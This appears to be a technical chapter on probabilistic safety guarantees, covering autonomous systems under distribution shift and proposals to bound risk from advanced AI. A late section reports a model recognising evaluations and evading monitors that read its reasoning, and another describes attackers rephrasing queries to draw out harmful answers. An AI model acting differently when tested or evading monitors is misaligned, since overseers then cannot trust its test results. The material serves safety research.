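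Peper and colleagues tested environment shifts on a simulated agent that must get within 2 units of a waypoint whose location it can only estimate. In an unchanged environment, the conformance confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. They then created ten shifted environments by adding a constant error of between 2.45 and 3 units to the estimates. The confidence was 0 in all ten, and the agent's success rate was between 2.5% and 50.5%. The conformance confidence perfectly separated the shifted environments from the unchanged one, but even the smallest added error was larger than the 2-unit target radius. They left out smaller shifts because they could not tell whether those environments still fitted the model.

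The agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs in the unchanged environment. Those runs alone give a lower bound of 99.5% on the probability of success, while the bound from the model was only 58%. An engineer who can run the whole system in the new environment should therefore count successes instead. The validation step needs only pairs of true and estimated states, so it is more useful when the engineer can record images but cannot yet risk a run.

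### One tile or the whole model

Peper and colleagues use the median confidence over all tiles as a single figure for the system, but their theorem carries the guarantee over only if every tile fits at once. They describe the lowest confidence of any tile as a conservative alternative. Even that is too high, since the probability that all tiles fit cannot exceed the probability that the worst one does. By the union bound, a 95% belief in the whole mountain-car model would require an average misfit probability of 0.005% per tile. They suggest concentrating on the states that matter most for the verification, which would make that target easier to reach.

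The first step has a similar gap. The published algorithm divides α among the error ranges of one tile but not among the 1,008 tiles, so the confidence level applies to each tile separately. Dividing α among all the tiles as well would make the intervals roughly 60% wider.

A system with low conformance confidence can still be safe. For example, clearer pictures in the new environment would reduce the network's errors. If the errors fell below the lower ends of the intervals, the new environment would fail the check even though the network makes fewer errors there than in the old one.

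### Adding the distance to the violation probability

Another approach is to enlarge the bound in advance. A distributionally robust guarantee holds for every distribution within a stated distance of the tested one. The simplest distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let P be the tested distribution, Q the new one and F the set of runs that violate the contract. If P(F) is at most δ and the total variation distance is at most ε, then

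Q(F) ≤ P(F) + |Q(F) − P(F)| ≤ δ + ε.

If the violation probability is 0.001 and ε = 0.02, the bound for the new environment is 0.021, which is 21 times as high. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent definition of the distance that explains why. If the distance is 0.02, we can pair the old runs with the new ones so that the two runs are identical in 98% of the pairs. The runs in the other 2% can differ in any way, so the bound has to allow for the case where all the old ones were safe and all the new ones are violations.

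An f-divergence measures how much the probabilities of runs have changed. If r is the ratio of a run's new probability to its old one, the divergence is the average of f(r) over the old distribution, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. With f(r) = ½|r − 1|, this is total variation again. With f(r) = (r − 1)², it is the chi-squared divergence, which weights large ratios heavily, so keeping it small prevents rare failures from becoming common.

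To derive the bound, sort all runs into violations and non-violations. This cannot increase the divergence, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. With only two outcomes and P(F) = δ, the divergence is (Q(F) − δ)²/(δ(1 − δ)), so if it is at most ε,

Q(F) ≤ δ + √(εδ(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.02, this bound is about 0.0055, even though a chi-squared divergence of 0.02 allows up to 7% of runs to change. The tighter bound depends on a stronger assumption. Aolaritei and colleagues point out that f-divergences cover only shifts that don't make possible anything that was impossible under the old distribution. If a type of vehicle had no chance of appearing in the tests and now appears on the road, the chi-squared divergence is infinite.

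### Measuring how far runs move

The Wasserstein distance measures how far runs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose we can pair old and new runs so that the average distance within a pair is w. Then at most a share w/R of the runs move by more than R. A new violation must come from one of these or from a run that was already within R of a violation, so

Q(F) ≤ P(the run is within R of a violation) + w/R.

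For example, if the car comes within 1 m of a crash in 0.1% of test runs, and the new environment changes its smallest gap by 2 cm on average, the bound is 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.021. In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) apply similar reasoning to sets that should contain a system's future trajectories. They make the sets large enough to tolerate perturbations of a chosen radius, and the shift then adds a term that depends on the ratio of the Wasserstein distance to that radius.

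Aolaritei and colleagues allow both kinds of change. Every example may move a little, and a small share may change completely. In conformal prediction, the small movements widen the prediction region and the complete changes reduce its coverage.

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) separates changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. In experiments on six datasets, its training method reduced the gap between promised and actual coverage to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. A gap of that size may be acceptable for a 90% prediction set, but it is 32 times a violation probability of 0.001.

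### Monitors that allow for a shift

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that watches the first part of a run and predicts whether the whole run will meet its requirement. A neural network predicts the remaining states, and the monitor uses them to compute a safety margin. It then subtracts an allowance for prediction error, based on how much the predicted margin exceeded the actual one in calibration runs.

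Ordinary conformal prediction sets the allowance at about the 1 − δ quantile of these past errors. With a total variation distance of ε, the allowance rises to about the 1 − δ + ε quantile. If ε is at least δ, the allowance is infinite and the monitor is useless, however many calibration runs there are.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extended the method to swarms of drones. These examples from the two papers all allow a failure probability of δ = 0.2:

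| System | Change after calibration | Estimated ε | Quantile needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 fighter jet | Standard deviation of the noise in its altitude rises from 3 to 3.5 feet | 0.142 | 94.2% |
| Robot arm | Range of starting positions for a box moves by 0.01 in both directions | 0.051 | 85.1% |
| One drone in a swarm of five | Reference speed falls from 6 to 5.9 | 0.172 | 97.2% |

In the F-16 example, only the monitor with the larger allowance reached the target of 80% correct bounds. The monitor without it also fell short for the swarm as a whole. The method therefore works in these tests, but a speed change of less than 2% used up 86% of the drone's permitted failure probability. If the permitted failure probability were 0.001, none of these shifts would leave a usable guarantee.

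The larger allowance does not correct for a poor predictor. With δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.217, three types of neural network gave correct bounds in 69%, 78% and 87% of 100 test runs. The least accurate type reached 87% because its errors were so spread out that its bounds were very cautious.

### Where the distance comes from

Zhao and colleagues estimated ε for the robot arm from 800 runs in each environment. They smoothed the two sets of prediction errors into curves and measured the area between them. But an engineer with 800 runs from the new environment could calibrate the monitor on them directly and would not need ε. Zhao and colleagues explain that they estimated ε only to validate the method, and that in practice it can be a tuning parameter, as in robust control. The guarantee then depends on an engineer's judgement of how different the new environment could be.

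Small distances are also hard to confirm. If an event has a probability near 50%, an estimate of that probability from 800 runs has a 95% margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. This is already larger than the ε of 0.02 in the earlier calculation, and total variation involves every event at once. The estimates of ε in these papers do not include a margin for sampling error.

The guarantee also depends on which quantities the engineer compares. In the F-16 example, the noise is independent at each of more than 100 time steps, and the total variation distance between whole trajectories is at least 0.46. This exceeds δ = 0.2, so a guarantee based on it would be vacuous. The estimate of 0.142 is usable because it compares only the errors in the predicted safety margin, which is all the theorem requires. To measure the distance between those errors, though, the engineer needs to know the outcomes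 of runs in the new environment.

Total variation can be large even when nothing has moved far. For the robot arm, shifting the starting range by 0.01 along both axes leaves about 90% of the old range inside the new one, so the total variation distance between the distributions of starting positions is 0.0975. Yet no box has to move by more than about 0.014. A Wasserstein bound could make use of this small distance if the arm normally operates with some margin.

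### A new module upstream

When engineers retrain a perception network, the planner receives a different distribution of inputs, even on the same roads in the same weather. Suppose a planner met its contract in 99.9% of runs with the old network. The new network's estimates are also always within 2 m of the true gap, but in 3% of runs they jump between 2 m too long and 2 m too short from one frame to the next. If these jumps make the planner brake late, it now breaks its contract in about 3% of runs. Adding the failure rates from separate perception and planner tests would miss this, because the planner was tested on the old network's outputs. A proof that the planner meets its contract for every sequence of estimates within 2 m of the true gap would still hold.

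We can extend the union bound to cover such a change. Suppose that at each step, whatever has happened before, the outputs of the old and new networks differ by at most ε in total variation. We can then pair runs of the two systems so that they stay identical until the first step at which the outputs differ. This happens with probability at most ε at each step, and so at most Tε over T steps. If the modules' violation probabilities in runs with the old network were δ₁ to δ_m, the probability of any violation with the new one is at most

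δ₁ + … + δ_m + Tε.

The shift counts only once, however many modules there are. For three modules at 0.001 each and Tε = 0.02, the bound is 0.023, whereas adding the shift to each module's figure would give 0.063. The shift's growth over time is a bigger problem. At ten frames a second, a difference of 0.001 per frame makes the bound vacuous after 100 seconds. A single different estimate can change the car's position and therefore every later image, so the bound counts the rest of that run as a possible failure.

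### A guarantee for each situation

A new environment often contains familiar conditions in different proportions. *CUBICS*, the August 2026 method by Herd, Kelly and Trapp, can handle this because it keeps a separate guarantee for each situation, such as rain at night. The overall failure probability is an average of the failure probabilities for each situation, weighted by the operational profile, so an engineer can reuse the guarantees in a new environment by changing the weights.

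The method expresses each guarantee in subjective logic, which separates belief from uncertainty. After r successes and f failures, the expected success probability is (r + 1)/(r + f + 2) with a neutral prior, and the uncertainty is 2/(r + f + 2). If the system assigns 80% probability to being in a particular situation, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for that situation and 0.2 to the counts for the others.

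Herd and colleagues first simulated eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 cycles. They then tested YOLOv12, an object detector, on 10,000 driving images. These are some of the results for detecting people:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
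| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall miss rate doesn't show how badly the detector does in fog. Suppose a car moves from a place with only clear days to one where 20% of the people it meets appear in fog at dawn or dusk. The detector misses 35% of people on clear days and 75% in fog, so reweighting raises the expected share of people missed from 35% to 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 75% = 43%. The total variation bound would be 35% + 20% = 55%, because it allows for the worst case instead of using the miss rate in fog.

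The 25% estimate for fog is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 8% to 45% even if the 22 detections are independent, and detections of people in the same image probably are not. Changing the prior from pessimistic to optimistic moves the estimate only from 22% to 28%, so the choice of prior matters less than the lack of data.

Herd and colleagues combined the results for the separate situations into one figure, which had the same expected value as the pooled count but 15 to 25 times the uncertainty, depending on the type of object. They think this more honestly reflects what the data support, but they didn't test which level of uncertainty is right. If the test images have the same mix of conditions as the road, the pooled count is a sound estimate for that mix. The separate guarantees are more useful when the mix changes.

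Labelling errors can undo this advantage. Under Herd and colleagues' formulas, if a tenth of the clear-day results are mislabelled, the expected success probability in fog rises from 25% to 63%, and the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to about 0.004. This suggests that such errors can lead to overconfidence in fog, although Herd and colleagues concluded that they do not after moving some of the clear-day results into other situations.

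Separate guarantees for each type of weather could also help with composition. An engineer can use the union bound to add the perception module's and planner's violation probabilities within each type of weather, then weight each sum by how often that weather occurs. Suppose the perception module's violation probability is 10% in fog and 0.1% in clear weather, and the planner's is 1% in fog and 0.2% in clear weather. The sums are 11% in fog and 0.3% in clear weather, so the overall bound is about 0.4% if 1% of runs are in fog and 2.4% if 20% are. The planner's figures still have to come from tests with the current perception network.

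Reweighting cannot correct for changes within a situation, such as fog denser than the fog in the tests, and it gives no figure for conditions that nobody defined. Defining situations more finely would reduce the first problem, but the number of situations grows quickly with the number of characteristics. Ten characteristics with three values each would produce 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the test images.

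## Proposals to bound the risk of advanced AI with probabilities

Separate guarantees for rain, fog and darkness help with a car because engineers can list most of the conditions it will meet. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose AI system that gives advice, writes software and acts on its own. It may also change its surroundings, so Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, recommend assuming from the start that the distribution will shift. They still think developers can give these systems quantitative safety guarantees, and they call designs that have them "guaranteed safe AI".

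### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to meet strict safety standards. Dalrymple and colleagues expect some AI systems to become at least as dangerous, and argue that developers of such systems should have to meet standards at least as strict. They cite bridge building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

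In their view, testing alone cannot provide enough evidence, because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore add three components to the AI system:

- A world model predicts what would happen in the world as a result of each output.
- A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
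- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

In contract terms, the world model is the assumption and the specification is the guarantee. The proof can be too long for anyone to read, because people only need to trust the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long.

Formal proofs used to require scarce experts, but Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do much of this work. That leaves the world model and the specification as the harder components, because it is difficult even to state a theorem about a neural network's effects on the world.

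Even a perfect proof leaves the risk that the world model is wrong. Suppose that at each step, a model that has been right so far has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. A system proved safe under the model then stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, a formula that Dalrymple and colleagues give in a footnote. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and 10,000 steps, this bound is about 0.37. To guarantee safety with 99.9% probability over the same number of steps, ε must be about 10⁻⁷.

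Critics may object that the world is too complex for any model to be this accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that accurate world models are possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or clarity. They suggest instead specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them, as PRISM does with open choices. Proving that anything useful is safe becomes harder as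 this set grows.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build these components is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple directed. It originally planned to fund specialised AI systems that would use its mathematical tools. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme dropped this plan in November 2025 because general AI models had improved so quickly, and decided to expand the tools so that the next generation of AI could use them.

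Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, has since taken over as director and sets out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme is moving towards applications, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first ones. Both are sensible places to start, since engineers already know how to write specifications for chips and many security properties. Success there would not solve the problem of specifying harm for a system that gives people advice.

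### A bound on the probability of harm

A world model can also be a probability distribution over many theories of how the world works. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive a guarantee from such a distribution in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They want to build a guardrail, a program that blocks any action whose probability of harm is above a threshold. This is difficult because the probability depends on which theory is true.

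Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee on which one unknown member is right. The average predicted risk can be far too low if the correct member is in the minority. The highest prediction is never too low, but relying on it lets one member with an unreasonable theory block every action. They therefore use the highest prediction among the theories that remain plausible given the data.

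Each theory i starts with a prior probability P(i), which Bayes' theorem updates to a posterior probability as data comes in. Rank the theories by posterior. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. Let i* be the true theory. If

α < δ × P(i*),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all proposed actions,

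P(harm under i*) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any plausible theory.

The proof uses Ville's inequality, as the barrier certificates for long runs do. The inverse of the true theory's posterior is a supermartingale, so the probability that the posterior ever falls below δ × P(i*) is at most δ. If the posterior never falls that low, it stays above α. The combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, so the true theory then always counts as plausible, and the maximum includes its prediction.

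As an example, take four theories that each started with a prior of 0.25:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 7% | 1% |
| C | 2.5% | 20% |
| D | 0.5% | 90% |

The average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is 1.1%. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. With α = 0.01, theories A, B and C are plausible and the bound is 20%. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.0025, which makes theory D plausible too and raises the bound to 90%.

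The data does not have to be independent, and conditions may change over time, provided the true theory describes the change. This is an advantage over most of the guarantees for cars and aircraft. The other conditions are demanding. The true theory must be on the list with a prior above 0, the posteriors must be exact, and harm must be a well-defined event that either happens or does not. P(i*) is also unknown, so the developer has to choose a very small α to be safe. With a million theories with equal priors and 95% confidence, a theory with a posterior of one in 20 million could be enough to block an action.

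Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. An agent earns a reward for each pull, but the machine explodes if the reward is too high. The rewards depend on a hidden string of ten bits, which gives 1,024 possible theories, so a guarantee at 95% confidence needs an α below 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the machine rarely exploded but the agent earned little. Middling values of α worked better, and the guardrail then performed about as well as one based on the average prediction, but the theorem guarantees little or nothing at those values.

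The bound also applies to each action separately, so the total risk can grow well beyond it. If a guardrail allows actions with a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of an explosion over 25 such actions is 93%. Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open, such as how to limit excessive caution and how to correct for errors in the neural network that would have to approximate the posteriors. Four of the seven authors are at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded.

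### How much confidence an argument deserves

A developer without such a guarantee can still present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) defines confidence as a degree of belief in the argument's conclusion, not the confidence level of a statistical test. The paper uses Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers check the argument's logic, then assign a probability to each basic claim and combine the probabilities.

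Their example is part of a case that an AI system does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. It claims that if the system enables a new type of attack, the developer will detect this and take the system offline within seven days. The probabilities are invented for illustration:

| Claim | Probability given the evidence | Probability that the evidence is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
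| The developer updates the safety case within 5 days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The developer takes the system offline within 1 day of the update | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A seventh probability, also 0.8, is for the claim that these three steps are enough. Multiplying all seven numbers gives 0.17. Adding the doubts gives 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so the lower bound is 0. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven numbers would have to be about 99.3%, and this argument is only a fragment of a full safety case.

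Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but only the product requires it, since the sum of doubts is the union bound. The product is probably too low if one team with one budget is responsible for all three steps. The conclusion can also be true when one of the claims is false. For example, if detection takes two days and the update takes four, the system still goes offline in time.

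Under both methods, every additional claim lowers the result, so an argument with three vague steps can score higher than the same argument split into thirty precise ones. Assurance 2.0 lets reviewers compensate by raising the result by hand, which brings back the personal judgement that the numbers were meant to limit. To make the inputs more reproducible, Barrett and colleagues use several language models to simulate a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and different models often make the same mistakes.

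### When doubt about the argument outweighs the computed risk

Suppose that a safety case puts the probability of a serious incident at one in a million per year, and that reviewers are 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, they think the probability is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then

0.95 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 10⁻³ ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 20,000, which is 50 times the computed figure.

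| Computed probability | Confidence in the argument | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 95% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 95% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 1 in 500,000 |

Making the computed probability a thousand times smaller barely changes the overall probability, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% cuts it by more than three quarters. Similarly, for redundant car sensors, a 1% doubt about whether the sensors failed independently accounted for most of the risk.

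The result also depends on the one-in-a-thousand probability that the argument is wrong. Without any evidence for that figure, the only safe value is 1, which raises the bound on the overall probability to 5%. The evidence has to come from outside the argument, such as from a limited release. Another option is to make a weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer may be able to support "the chance of damage above a given amount is at most 1%" with more confidence than "the system poses no risk".

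### Rare behaviour among billions of queries

Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but a popular model answers billions a day. If a model answers a thousand independent queries without a failure, developers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query. Because a model's answers to the same query vary at random, they measure the probability that the query produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it is tiny, and call this the query's elicitation probability.

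They then extrapolate from the most dangerous queries. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n the score

−ln(−ln p(n))

often grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, plus a constant. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

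Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in n. The straight line implies that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase:

| One query in | Has an elicitation probability above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
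| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured the probability that several Claude models would give a specific harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

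The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 50. Since 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. In most of these errors, both the predicted and the actual probability were tiny, because the model had to produce an exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

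These forecasts have no confidence level and are often too low, so an engineer cannot add them up as if they were upper bounds. A developer can still use them as a warning that a behaviour absent from testing will probably appear in use. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as they had measured, and forecasting for billions of queries would require extrapolating much further. The forecasts also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries.

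### What counts as harm

Whether a piece of advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer can use something measurable instead, such as the number of complaints, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system that optimises for such a measure can satisfy it while still doing harm. Specifications have to be more accurate for more capable systems.

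They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also have to define what a system should aim for. A developer can also choose a specification that is stricter than necessary, or define safety for the whole system rather than for each component, since a collision is easier to define than a correct interpretation of every image. No definition as clear as that of a collision is available for advice or persuasion.

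Bengio and colleagues treat different interpretations of harm as different theories, so that the guardrail accounts for every plausible one. This protects against choosing the wrong interpretation, but each added theory can also block harmless actions. Data can't always show which theory is right. For example, the theories "harm occurred" and "somebody recorded harm" make the same predictions as long as every harmful event is recorded correctly.

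### Users who look for failures

All the sampling bounds assume that the people who use a system resemble the people who tested it. An attacker who wants instructions for a weapon tries many phrasings and keeps what works. If they find a query with the 1.7% elicitation probability from the forecast above and send it 100 times, they have an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The average failure rate over ordinary queries doesn't measure this risk. Adding the total variation distance to the bound doesn't help, because an attacker's queries can differ so much from ordinary ones that the distance is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous.

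A contract proven to hold for every input also holds for the inputs an attacker finds, which is one of the main arguments for proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. For a system without a proof, a developer can monitor real use and keep updating the forecast as attackers change their methods, as Jones and colleagues suggest. This would show whether the danger is growing, though some attacks may succeed before the forecast is updated.

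### Models that recognise tests

Test results are informative about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

In one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI left an illegitimate shortcut open during difficult hacking problems. The model never used the shortcut, but in about half of the runs its written reasoning discussed how it would be graded. OpenAI later added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

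The effect on a bound is easy to calculate in the worst case, where the model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Only the tests it fails to recognise then provide evidence about real use. These are the upper bounds on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, after 3,000 tests without a failure:

| Share of tests recognised | Tests that still count | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
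| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 99% | 30 | 10% |
| All | 0 | 100% |

This problem would be manageable if developers knew the recognition rate, since a rate of 50% only doubles the bound. But the true rate is hard to measure because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The tests it doesn't recognise may also be unusual in other ways. A model that recognises a test would not necessarily behave worse in real use, and GPT-6 Astra might have avoided the shortcut anyway.

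Tests that resemble real work should be harder for an AI to recognise as tests. OpenAI used records of its staff's work with Codex, its coding agent, to simulate how GPT-6 Astra would behave in use and forecast how often it would misbehave. A guardrail like the one Bengio and colleagues propose would avoid part of the problem, because it assesses each action when the AI proposes it, both in tests and in real use. Its estimates of harm would still have to be accurate in situations that differ from the data.

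### Proving safety, finding weak points and making decisions

The strongest reason to treat a combined number as proof of safety is that it can cover failures nobody has seen, and outsiders can check the proof without trusting the developer. This works best when both the setting and the requirement are simple. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and software that translates a program into another language without changing what it does. For a general-purpose system, each input to the number may rest on judgement. Barrett and colleagues report that Assurance 2.0's creators recommend using combined probabilities mainly for less critical systems and treating their absolute values with caution.

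Even when probabilities are too uncertain to prove safety, a developer can use them to decide where to work next, because this requires only a comparison. In the seven-day example, one doubt is that new attacks have gone undetected for weeks in the past, and another is that managers under commercial pressure might keep the system online. Barrett and colleagues assume that settling the first doubt would raise the probability of the detection claim from 0.6 to 0.85, and that settling the second would raise the probability of the shutdown claim from 0.8 to 0.9. The combined probability would rise from 0.17 to 0.25 if the doubt about detection were settled and to 0.20 if the doubt about managers were settled, so better evidence about detection would help more. The union bound stays at 0 either way, but the sum of doubts behind it falls from 1.5 to 1.25 or 1.4, which gives the same ranking. The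 ranking is reliable only if the differences are larger than the errors in the estimates.

A risk threshold is useful because somebody has to decide whether to release the system, even when the risk estimate is uncertain. If a regulator sets the threshold in advance, for example as the permitted frequency of accidents of each size, developers know what they have to show and can't relax it after seeing the results. They may still be tempted to adjust their estimates until the total risk falls below the threshold, so outsiders need to check those estimates.

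A threshold can also narrow a disagreement. Suppose the limit for a serious incident is one in 10,000 per year, and the safety case again gives a probability of one in a million, with 95% confidence in the argument. The system meets the limit if the probability of an incident when the argument is wrong is below about one in 500. The developer and the regulator needn't agree whether that probability is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, because the system meets the limit either way. If the regulator thinks it could be one in 100, the developer needs either better evidence about that probability or a stronger argument.
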